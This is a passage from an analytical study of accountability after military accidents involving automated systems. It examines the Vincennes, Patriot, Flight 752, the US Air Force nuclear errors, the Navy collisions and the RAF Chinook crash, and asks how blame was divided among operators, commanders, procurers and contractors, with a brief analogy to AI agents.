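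Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in Fogarty's report and none to RCA. He argues that military boards of inquiry avoid the design process because their officers do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The Vincennes inquiry only partly supports this. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted a label reading "ascending" or "descending", close to what Jaffe had asked for more than a decade earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised to modify the displays. The inquiry recognised a design problem and sought to fix the equipment, but it made no finding about the procurers or the contractor who had left the indicator out.

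### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery but caused no casualties.

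A Patriot battery first shot down a friendly aircraft late on 22 March 2003, when a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and on screen it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew challenged it electronically, got no answer and fired, killing both men on board.

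The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a chain of faults that began long before the launch:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world and not just the ones Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification system had failed, probably through a loss of power, without any warning to its crew.
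- The battery had not received one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, they would probably have seen the Tornado reclassified, since its flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The published recommendations covered equipment, planning and procedures and proposed no penalties, though Britain could not have disciplined an American crew anyway.

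The second shootdown shows more clearly how automatic mode can change an operator's role. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units put their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

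An Army board later recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, considers this unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. He does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand. If it did, the tactical director came close to being a moral crumple zone, because he was personally penalised for a launch he had not knowingly ordered, in a mode whose behaviour he had either forgotten or never been told about. He did have some control, however. The Navy's regional commander wrote that the director had failed to call up further data on the target, which standing instructions required him to do, and that a "hold fire" order could have destroyed the missile in flight.

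### Why the crews trusted the machine

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues warned early on that Patriot's software handled ambiguous targets badly, and when the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for operators to control each step.

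Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation. Afterwards, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training, much of it in rote drills. Hawley argues that people are poor at watching a system that almost always works and then intervening correctly within seconds. A general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the same general had complained of crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The laboratory's review initially focused on the operators, but it eventually warned against putting too much of the blame on them.

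Other inquiries support Hawley, who had an obvious interest in showing that his warnings were right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that operators were trained to trust the software and that operation was "largely automatic". This approach suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many flights, the system was likely to misidentify at least one aircraft even if such errors were very rare.

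The Board also reported that the identification system for friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as many training exercises had shown. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Someone in the procurement system presumably knew about these exercises, but the Board recommended repairs and changes to software and training, not an investigation of who had let the problem continue. Overall, the Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

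The Air Force then took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence, and Hawley reports that the Air Force still held that authority in 2017. The change restricted every battery, whatever its crew had done, and did not remove any commander or procurement official from their post.

### The suit against Raytheon

White's widow, Akiko White, sued Raytheon, the contractor that makes Patriot, alleging that the company knew the system misidentified friendly aircraft and sold it anyway. Stearns (2008) dismissed the case, *White v. Raytheon Company*, before trial.

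American law gives contractors that build military equipment a defence against claims of faulty design. A company must show that:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the company warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Raytheon argued that the Army had known the limits of Patriot's identification software for years and had accepted them. It also pointed to the tactical director's mistakes, the Army's untried arrangement of its batteries and the possibility that White had not switched on his own identification equipment. But the company said it could not prove any of this without classified documents, which the Secretary of the Army had declared state secrets. The judge accepted that White's widow could make an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon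 could not defend itself fairly in open court.

Secrecy therefore protected Raytheon without any finding on whether Patriot was defective or whether the Army had approved the defect. In 1991, an appeals court opinion by Judge Winter had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against manufacturers of a missile defence system that allegedly failed to protect an American frigate. These cases complicate the expectation that blame reaches a contractor when someone knew of a specific defect beforehand, because that knowledge must also be usable in court. Raytheon's defence also shows how a contractor can push blame down to the operator and up to the military at the same time.

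### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died, many of them Iranians who lived in Canada. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. The authorities denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner, then attributed the shootdown to human error. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, accepted full responsibility on television but kept his post.

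Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew of a mobile missile unit had moved their vehicle and failed to realign its radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator reported a target, but the message never reached his superiors. He got no reply and fired two missiles without the permission that procedure required.

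This account details one unit's errors, but Canada's air safety investigators objected that it did not explain why the Guards had fired at an airliner on a scheduled route or why the airspace was open. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a planned attack, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for keeping civilian flights in the air during a military alert and for weak control over the missile units. The team had no access to the crew, the equipment or the military's records, so it could check Iran's account only against outside evidence.

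In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces. It held the commander of the missile unit mainly responsible for firing and sentenced him to 13 years in prison (ten in some reports). Despite his title, he was an operator. The other nine received between one and three years. The association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that punished subordinates and protected the leaders, and Canada and its partners objected to the trial's lack of transparency. That July, Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice, alleging among other things that Iran had failed to conduct a fair and impartial prosecution.

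The families cannot prove from the court's sentences alone that senior officers deserved prison. But their objection does not require the account of the misaligned radar to be false. Even if every detail is true, someone decided to leave the airspace open, and someone ran a command network in which an urgent message could fail to arrive.

### Did the state's story decide the penalty?

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Flight 752, 2020 |
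|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 | 3 | 176 |
| Official explanation | Reasonable self-defence, with Iran mainly to blame | Many causes; one operator also at fault in the second case | Operator error and firing without permission |
| Operators | One censure, withdrawn | One reprimand recommended | 13 years for the unit commander |
| Higher commanders | No sanction; the ship's captain decorated | No known sanction | No known sanction for senior leaders |
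| Procurers | No known sanction | No known sanction | No known sanction |
| Contractor | No known sanction | Suit dismissed | No known sanction |

The Vincennes and Flight 752 fit the political explanation well. The US government insisted that the Vincennes's captain had done what the nation expected, and then cancelled even a private letter to his adviser. The Iranian government, which could no longer deny the shootdown and faced protests at home and demands from several other governments, said that a small unit had broken the rules. The number of deaths does not explain the difference. Nor does the quality of the evidence against the operators, since the Vincennes tapes contradicted the crew's account almost line by line.

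A simpler explanation is that institutions punish operators who break rules. Rogers had permission to fire, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement. The Iranian unit, by the official account, had no permission, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case had allegedly ignored instructions. This explanation fits all the cases, including the two Patriot shootdowns. The political explanation doesn't easily separate those two, because the same government had reason to regret both. The only recommended reprimand followed the F/A-18 case, in which investigators thought an operator had missed a required step.

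The two explanations overlap because the state with a political interest in who is blamed usually also decides whether anyone broke a rule. Lustig passed on a crucial report without looking at his display, which Crist thought deserved a censure and Crowe did not consider culpable. In Iran, a closed military process found that the unit had fired without permission, and outsiders could not check this finding. The Patriot findings are more credible about whether the crew broke a rule, since a British board investigating British deaths also cleared the American crew. Three cases from two countries' armed forces are too few to show how much of the difference in blame comes from politics and how much from conduct.

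Who is blamed may depend most on whether the operator's act can be separated from the commander's. On the Vincennes, the captain turned the firing key himself with his admiral's agreement, so condemning the shot would have condemned them both. The finding that the Iranian unit fired alone allowed Iran to admit a terrible error without convicting its leadership. A company whose AI agent does serious harm could face a similar choice. If a manager approved the agent's action, the company has a reason to defend the decision as sensible, but if an employee approved it without authority, the company can admit the mistake and dismiss the employee, even when the software made the mistake easy to make.

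## A nuclear weapons error and two Navy collisions

Most senior officers escaped serious sanctions after My Lai, Abu Ghraib and the air defence failures, but senior leaders lost their jobs in two other American cases. The US Air Force's top civilian and top general lost their posts in 2008 after two errors with nuclear weapons and their parts. The US Navy removed commanders up to the head of a fleet in 2017 after two collisions at sea. In both services, local commanders lost their posts after the first failure came to light, and senior leaders lost theirs only after the second.

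### The flight from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and none of them should have carried a nuclear warhead, but six did. The bomber stood overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew south with pilots who did not know it was carrying nuclear warheads. Airmen at Barksdale discovered the mistake that evening, about 36 hours after it began.

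The missiles came in two packages of six, called pylons. Minot's munitions staff had replaced the formal schedule for tracking missiles with an informal one, which did not show that one pylon was unprepared. Major General Richard Newton listed five further failures in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007):

1. Staff in the storage area did not examine all the pylons.
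2. A trailer crew began hooking up the pylons before the inspection was over.
3. The same crew did not verify what the missiles carried.
4. The munitions control centre did not consult a database that would have revealed the mistake.
5. The bomber's radar navigator spot-checked only the pylon that was correctly prepared.

A deputy maintenance chief at Minot had even noticed a discrepancy in the pylon's number, but did not report it to a supervisor.

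The Air Force relieved the commander of Minot's munitions squadron soon after the flight. In October it relieved three colonels. Air & Space Forces Magazine identified them as Bruce Emig, who led Minot's bomb wing, Cynthia Lundell, who led its maintenance group, and Todd Westhauser, who led Barksdale's operations group. In early 2008 the Air Force told a Senate committee that it had removed seven leaders in all and had taken action under military law against 13 people.

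A reporter later told the Air Force's leaders that they had punished 70 to 80 junior airmen, far more than they had senior officers. General Norton Schwartz replied that the Air Force had also sanctioned four commanders, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Acting Secretary Donley and Gen. Schwartz* (2008). The reporter's figure probably included people whom the Air Force had only suspended from nuclear work. It suspended 90 at first, then reinstated some when its investigator found that about 25 had failed in a duty. If so, the penalties were less skewed toward junior airmen than they seemed.

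Still, blame stopped at the rank of colonel. Newton called the flight an isolated incident and said the Air Force's procedures were sound.

### The fuses sent to Taiwan

That explanation lasted five months, until the Pentagon learned in March 2008 that the military had mistakenly shipped four nose-cone assemblies to Taiwan in August 2006. The assemblies arm and fuse nuclear warheads, but contained no explosives or nuclear material. Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed Admiral Kirkland Donald, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate.

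Donald traced both errors to a "gradual erosion of nuclear standards" and weak oversight by Air Force leaders, who had failed to fix a problem known for more than a decade. On 5 June Gates announced the resignations of the Air Force's secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. Gates explained in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008) that disciplining the generals and colonels below them would not have dealt with the broader problem. He also complained that the Air Force's leaders had not started a thorough investigation until he intervened.

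Penalties for the officers below followed in September. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies* lists 15 people, and the Associated Press' *Air Force, Army officers punished for nuclear lapse* (2008) adds two from the Army:

- **Six Air Force generals:** one letter of reprimand and five letters of admonishment, a milder rebuke.
- **Nine Air Force colonels:** five reprimands, three admonishments and one letter of counselling. Three of the nine also lost their commands.
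- **Two Army generals:** "memorandums of concern", according to CBS News.

One of the six generals, Lieutenant General Michael Hamel, had held a senior acquisition post as the Air Force's programme executive officer for space. His letter faulted him for not correcting recurring deficiencies in engineering support for missile parts. He had already asked to retire, as had two of the others. Two generals stayed in command because the Air Force said it needed them to repair the system they had overseen, and one had already moved on in a routine rotation. All six were sanctioned, but none lost a command as a result.

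Nobody was hurt in either error, whereas the Vincennes killed 290 people and its captain received a medal. The size of the harm therefore can't explain how far blame rose. Repetition is probably a better explanation. Gates said the second incident had persuaded him that the problems were systemic, and called it "the trigger" for the dismissals. A single incident can be blamed on one base, but it is harder to blame one base for two incidents involving different units and equipment.

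The choice of investigator probably mattered too. Air Combat Command conducted the first inquiry into the flight and had authority over the commanders it relieved. Donald came from another service and reported to Gates, who had no Air Force career to protect. The investigators of My Lai and the Vincennes did not have that independence.

Politics may also explain the dismissals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gates Case* points out that Gates had repeatedly clashed with Wynne and Moseley before he removed them, and describes the double dismissal as unprecedented in modern American military history. When a reporter raised these disputes, Gates said he had relied entirely on Donald's report. The two explanations could both be partly true, since a leader who has already lost a superior's confidence is easier to dismiss. The disputes make the case weaker evidence about what happens to leaders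 on good terms with their superiors.

### The Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain

On 17 June 2017 the Navy destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned. On 21 August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. Both ships belonged to the 7th Fleet, which patrols the western Pacific.

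Official notices record some of the outcomes below, and news reports record the rest. The notices include the U.S. Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018) and *CTF 70 and DESRON 15 commanders relieved due to loss of confidence* (2017).

| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dakota Bordeaux | Helmsman, McCain | Demotion, loss of pay, probation |
| Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler | Trained the McCain's helmsmen | Guilty plea to dereliction of duty; demotion |
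| Lt. j.g. Sarah Coppock | Lead officer on the bridge, Fitzgerald | Guilty plea to dereliction; reprimand, two-thirds of pay for three months |
| Lt. Irian Woodley | On duty with Combs, Fitzgerald | Charges dropped; referred to a board on leaving the Navy |
| Lt. Natalie Combs | Tactical action officer, Fitzgerald | Charges dropped; letter of censure |
| Cmdr. Jesse Sanchez | Second in command, McCain | Removal from post |
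| Cmdr. Sean Babbitt | Second in command, Fitzgerald | Removal from post, reprimand |
| Cmdr. Alfredo Sanchez | Captain, McCain | Relief of command; guilty plea to dereliction; reprimand, $6,000 of pay |
| Cmdr. Bryce Benson | Captain, Fitzgerald | Relief of command; charges dropped; letter of censure |
| Capt. Jeffrey Bennett | Commander, destroyer squadron | Relief of command |
| Rear Adm. Charles Williams | Commander, task force | Relief of command |
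| Vice Adm. Joseph Aucoin | Commander, 7th Fleet | Relief of command |
| Vice Adm. Thomas Rowden | Head of surface forces | Left his post early |
| Adm. Scott Swift | Commander, Pacific Fleet | Early retirement |
| Adm. John Richardson | Chief of Naval Operations | No known sanction |

As with the Air Force, the sanctions reached higher ranks after the second failure. *Sailors Could Face Criminal Charges* (2017) reports that the Navy relieved the Fitzgerald's three leaders in August but removed no one above the ship until the McCain had also collided. It then relieved Aucoin, and in September his replacement relieved Williams and Bennett. Swift announced his retirement a week later, after losing a nomination for a higher command. The Maritime Executive's *Four More Sailors Punished Over U.S. Navy Destroyer Collisions* reported that Rowden was already about to retire and left his post a little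 early, so his departure barely counts as a sanction.

Many of the lower-ranking sailors received nonjudicial punishment, which a commander imposes at a hearing without a trial. *Navy to reverse guilty verdict for officer in Fitzgerald collision* (Military Times, 2018) reports that 17 sailors from the two ships had received it by February 2018. Most service members can refuse such a hearing and demand a court-martial, but sailors attached to a ship cannot. The sailors' own chain of command therefore judged their share of the blame.

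### Why the homicide charges failed

In January 2018 the Navy announced negligent homicide charges against both captains and three junior officers from the Fitzgerald. USNI News' *Former Fitzgerald, McCain COs Face Negligent Homicide, Dereliction of Duty Charges* (2018) lists the commanders the Navy had already removed. No commander above the two captains faced a criminal charge. In June the Navy dropped the homicide charges against Benson, Combs and Woodley, as USNI News' *Navy Drops Homicide Charges* (2018) reported. Coppock and Alfredo Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction, and nobody was convicted of homicide.

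Benson and Combs fought the remaining charges, and the Navy's own leaders damaged the case against them. Military law forbids "unlawful command influence", in which superiors say or do things that could sway a court-martial or appear to sway it. The judge in Benson's case ruled in December 2018 that public statements by Richardson and his deputy had created that appearance. The judge then disqualified the admiral overseeing the prosecution for no longer being impartial. In April 2019 the Navy dropped both cases "for legal reasons", although an official denied that the disputes over command influence had decided the matter, according to Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision, months of legal fury end* (2019).

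Benson's lawyer argued that the Navy had spent months insisting that captains are responsible for every risk aboard, but had never tested that rule in court. The rule is enough to relieve a captain of command, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the captain neglected a particular duty and that the neglect led to the deaths. The admirals made this harder to prosecute by repeating the broader rule in public.

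The evidence against Benson was mixed. He went to his cabin while an inexperienced team steered through heavy traffic at night, and he sent no senior officer to supervise them. But a Navy report found that the Fitzgerald had been at sea almost constantly in early 2017, that its crew was exhausted, and that masking tape covered broken radar buttons. Coppock never spoke to the ship's combat information centre, where Combs was on duty, during the watch. Navy Secretary Richard Spencer's censure nevertheless called Benson "singularly responsible for assessing and balancing risk". Combs's lawyer replied that admirals, not a lieutenant, had set the pace that left crews short of training and ships short of repairs.

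### The touch screens on the McCain

On the McCain, the equipment played a larger part. In 2016 the Navy replaced the ship's traditional controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, a set of touch screens built by Northrop Grumman. The system let as few as three sailors do bridge work that had taken a dozen or more. By March 2017 the McCain's engineers were calling it "unstable". In a 2019 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues counted 63 alerts in August alone, most of them about steering and quickly fixed.

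Alfredo Sanchez, the captain, had come to distrust the automated functions and often ran the system in a backup manual mode. Normally two sailors must both confirm a transfer of steering from one station to another. In backup mode, any station can take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge. Sanchez did not know that he had removed this safeguard. The collision then developed in under four minutes:

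1. The helmsman, Bordeaux, was struggling to control both steering and speed. Sanchez ordered a second sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to take over the speed from the next station.
2. During the handover, steering also passed to Mitchell's station. A small line of green text on each screen showed who had control, but neither man noticed it. At 5:20:39 a.m. Bordeaux reported that he had lost steering.
3. The ship's two propeller shafts, which normally change speed together, had become separate during the transfer. When Mitchell slowed the ship, only the left shaft slowed, and the McCain turned left.
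4. Sailors at the stern pressed a red button to take over the steering. A sailor on the bridge pressed another red button, thinking it would send control to the stern, and took control back instead.
5. The stern regained control, but at 5:23:58 the tanker struck the ship.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found no malfunction. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The crew's confusion and the use of backup mode contributed. In a separate finding on the design, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the board said the touch screens had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

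This resembles the missing altitude arrow on the Vincennes, except that an agency outside the military investigated the McCain and criticised the design directly.

The crew also made mistakes. The board concluded that they would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the emergency button on the bridge as soon as steering seemed to fail. Sanchez had also rejected advice to put extra sailors on watch, because he wanted them to rest. But he chose backup mode partly because of the equipment. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute quotes a finding from the Navy's review that the steering display was "so dense that it was unusable", which led crews to switch modes habitually.

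### What happened to the buyers and the builder

Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the system. The Navy chose Northrop Grumman to install an improved version, with physical throttles and simpler screens, on its destroyers. No American inquiry named the officials behind the design, whereas the British review of the 2006 Nimrod crash named individuals and companies.

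Butler, the chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen, fared worse. The Navy prosecuted him partly for failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the system, on which he had received at most an hour of instruction. He admitted clearing sailors from another ship for duty without proper training. But the manual aboard was three years out of date, and higher command had waived the requirement for a specialist technician. While the Navy was deciding whom to prosecute, its engineers were writing new instructions that told every destroyer captain to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had ordered. The judge refused Butler's request at sentencing to keep his rank, which he said was worth $200,000 in retirement pay.

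A Navy spokesman said the system had not played a major role and blamed human error, complacency and disregard for the rules. Other ships used the system for years without a major accident, but the Navy had known about some of its weaknesses. In 2014 it discovered that one component malfunctioned when tracking more than 150 ships at once, and told sailors to delete some tracks before the total got that high. Crews dealt with many later faults by restarting the system.

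These workarounds may have protected procurement officials from blame. The Navy's database for problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the touch screens until 2018, the year after the collision. Koster was demoted after My Lai because of warnings he had demonstrably received. If sailors restart a faulty system and carry on without reporting it, procurement officials may never receive a warning that an investigator could later cite as evidence.

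Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone comes close to describing what happened to Bordeaux and Butler after the McCain collision. They had little control over the system's design or the Navy's training, and both lost rank. The idea fits the case as a whole less well, because the Navy also removed their captain and three commanders above him. The officials and engineers who had put the screens on the bridge escaped blame.

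### Two shields against lawsuits

Two Supreme Court doctrines make it hard for injured service members to reach those officials and engineers in court.

The first comes from *Feres v. United States* (1950). Rudolph Feres, a soldier, had died in a barracks fire, and his executor blamed an unsafe heating plant. The court ruled that service members and their families cannot sue the federal government for injuries arising from military service, even when the government was negligent. Supporters argue that such suits would lead judges to second-guess military orders, and that the government already pays benefits for deaths and injuries. Critics answer that Congress had let people sue the government for negligence and had excluded only combatant activities in wartime. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the critics in a 1987 dissent. Congress has since allowed administrative claims for malpractice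 by military doctors, but not for accidents such as a collision at sea.

The second doctrine protects contractors. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court voted five to four to create a defence for equipment built to government specifications, and Raytheon later invoked it over the Patriot. Scalia wrote for the majority that military designs trade safety against combat performance, and that the government should make that choice without a jury revisiting it. He added that contractors would otherwise raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits. The dissenters objected that the court had invented an immunity that Congress had declined to pass.

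If the family of a McCain sailor had sued the Navy and Northrop Grumman, *Feres* would have blocked the claim against the Navy, however poor its training. Northrop Grumman could have argued that the Navy wanted any station to be able to take the steering in an emergency, which is the kind of trade-off that *Boyle* protects. The NTSB's finding of no malfunction would have helped the company show that its product met the specifications. Evidence that the Navy already knew about the weaknesses would also have helped the company, because a contractor need not warn the government about dangers the government already knows of, and the family could not have used that evidence against the Navy.

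These doctrines explain why nobody at this level had to pay, but not why nobody lost a job, since the Navy was free to discipline its procurement officials or choose another supplier. The doctrines also would not protect an AI company from lawsuits by a private hospital's patients, because both depend on the government's position. The makers and sellers of AI systems are therefore more exposed to such lawsuits than the firms that build warships.

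### The Bonhomme Richard

After fire destroyed the amphibious assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego in July 2020, the Navy charged a junior sailor, Seaman Apprentice Ryan Mays, with arson. It also examined why the crew and its superiors had been so badly prepared for a fire. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Takes Accountability Actions after USS Bonhomme Richard Fire Investigation* (2022) lists 27 decisions on individuals, including six guilty findings at nonjudicial hearings and six cases with no action. The captain and his second in command received reprimands and lost pay. Two rear admirals received letters of instruction, and the Navy's secretary censured a retired vice admiral who had led the Pacific surface force. The sanctions against leaders required no trial, and none included prison. The Navy did try Mays, one of the most junior people aboard, and a military judge acquitted him in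 September 2022.

### Firings for failure and firings for misconduct

Counts of fired commanders can exaggerate how often militaries punish operational failures, because many commanders are fired over personal conduct. In January 2013, the Associated Press counted 255 commanders fired across all four services since 2005. Of these, 78, or about 30 percent, were fired for sexual offences, including harassment and adultery. Others were fired for drinking and other misconduct, so the share fired after a failed mission or an accident must be well below 70 percent.

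Courts-martial can treat personal misconduct more severely, too. The U.S. Navy list that records Sanchez's sentence for dereliction contributing to ten deaths also includes another captain, who pleaded guilty the same month to conduct unbecoming an officer. That captain lost $14,088 in pay, more than twice what Sanchez lost, and had to spend 60 days under restriction. Two cases are too few to show much about courts-martial in general, but the contrast is understandable because an officer who misbehaves has usually chosen to, while responsibility for a collision is spread across a crew, its superiors and its equipment.

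The Army's record in Afghanistan also suggests that blame rarely reaches as high as it did in the Air Force and Navy cases. After deadly battles at Wanat in 2008 and at Ganjgal and Kamdesh in 2009, the Army reprimanded officers in the field but spared the generals above them. It later withdrew the reprimands for Wanat, where nine American soldiers had died. The Marine Corps went further after Taliban fighters broke into Camp Bastion in September 2012, killing two Marines and destroying six jets. A year later, its commandant forced two generals into retirement for failing to protect the base. The generals were themselves responsible for the defences that failed, so the Marine Corps could not easily blame a guard or a junior officer.

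## Two Royal Air Force crashes

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Chinook helicopter in 1994 and a Nimrod surveillance aircraft in 2006, and blame officially fell on people at opposite ends of the hierarchy. Two senior RAF commanders found the Chinook's dead pilots grossly negligent, and the finding stood for 16 years. After the Nimrod crash, a barrister appointed by the government blamed ten people by name across the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and two contractors, including two four-star officers.

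### The finding against the Chinook's pilots

On 2 June 1994 Chinook ZD576 left Northern Ireland for Fort George, near Inverness, with four crew and 25 passengers who worked in security and intelligence. Seventeen minutes later it flew into a hill on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland, killing everyone on board.

*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes how little evidence survived. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. Data from the navigation computer showed that the crew had selected their next waypoint about a mile before the impact. The new course lay to the left, but the helicopter kept heading for the hill. Seconds before the crash it was climbing at about 1,000 feet a minute and 150 knots, which suggested a routine climb rather than an emergency one. It struck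 the hill at 810 feet. Witnesses reported cloud and fog over the hill, and pilots who lost sight of the ground in that area were supposed to climb to at least 2,400 feet.

A Board of Inquiry of three RAF officers reported in February 1995 that the pilots had most probably chosen too slow a climb to clear the hill. But it found neither pilot negligent, because it could not establish how or why they had got into that position.

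The report then went up the chain of command, where senior officers could change its findings. Air Vice Marshal John Day had convened the Board and commanded the group that owned the helicopter. He concluded that both pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree". He thought they could have slowed down or turned away while they could still see, or climbed to a safe altitude, but did none of these. Air Chief Marshal William Wratten, the head of Strike Command, which controlled most British combat aircraft, agreed.

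### "Absolutely no doubt whatsoever"

RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". This rule made up for the fact that a dead pilot had no one to speak for him at the Board and his family could not appeal. A living pilot, by contrast, could question witnesses before the Board and would get a full rehearing at any court-martial.

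The strict standard of proof dated from 1983, when an RAF working party under Air Commodore D. J. Hine reviewed how Boards assigned blame. One senior officer told it that aircrew in hopeless emergencies were delaying ejection to try to fix the problem, because they expected to be found negligent if they ejected. Hine's group wanted to take accident investigation away from the chain of command, but several RAF commands objected. By Hine's account, Strike Command also vetoed a compromise that would have created a pool of independent Board presidents. The standard of proof was the main protection that survived. Twelve years later, the head of Strike Command endorsed the finding against Tapper and Cook.

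The MoD defended the finding by arguing that the rule excluded cases of genuine doubt but did not require commanders to accept implausible theories that had no evidence behind them. It also said that a mechanical failure late in the flight would not excuse the pilots, because their earlier negligence would still have contributed to the crash.

Lord Philip (a retired judge) and three politicians rejected the first argument in 2011. They read the rule as stricter than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so even a speculative doubt would prevent a finding of negligence. The second argument works only if the pilots were negligent before anything failed, and nobody could establish the order of events without a recorder.

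Philip and colleagues also faulted the two commanders' reasoning. The engineering investigator found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, apart from a possible fault in the radar altimeter, but he could not verify that the helicopter had been working properly before it hit the hill. Day disregarded this caution and relied on his own judgement. Both commanders declined to consider why experienced pilots would have acted against their training, because they thought that would be speculation. In effect, they presumed negligence because the pilots were responsible for the aircraft. The legal advice Day obtained was unclear and inaccurate, which partly excuses him.

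### Engine software and the release to service

ZD576 was a Mark 2 Chinook, an upgraded model that was still new to the RAF. It had arrived in Northern Ireland two days before the crash and had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade. On the Mark 2, a new computer system called the Full Authority Digital Electronic Control controlled the engines.

The MoD's test centre at Boscombe Down could not verify the system's software and called the risk "unquantifiable". In 1993 it declined to support the aircraft's release, although it proposed extra checks and limits on weight and icing conditions. Sir Donald Spiers, the MoD's Controller Aircraft, then issued an interim release for the Mark 2 on 9 November 1993 that made those limits compulsory, and Air Chief Marshal Sir Anthony Bagnall issued the RAF's own release soon afterwards. Full release followed in September 1998, after the manufacturer had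 updated the software.

These documents show that the MoD accepted a known uncertainty, but not that the software caused the crash. The engineering investigator found signs that both engines were working normally at the time, but he could not rule out a jam in the flight controls.

### Sixteen years to withdraw a finding

| Inquiry | Main question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| RAF Board of Inquiry, 1995 | What caused the crash, and was the aircrew negligent? | Probable pilot error, no negligence |
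| Reviewing commanders, 1995 | Was the Board right? | Gross negligence by both pilots |
| Fatal Accident Inquiry (a Scottish court), 1996 | What caused the deaths? | Cause unknown |
| Commons Defence Committee, 1998 | What were the wider lessons? | Chinook fleet reasonably safe; no view on the cause |
| Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2000 | How did the Mark 2 enter service? | Flawed acceptance; gross negligence unproven |
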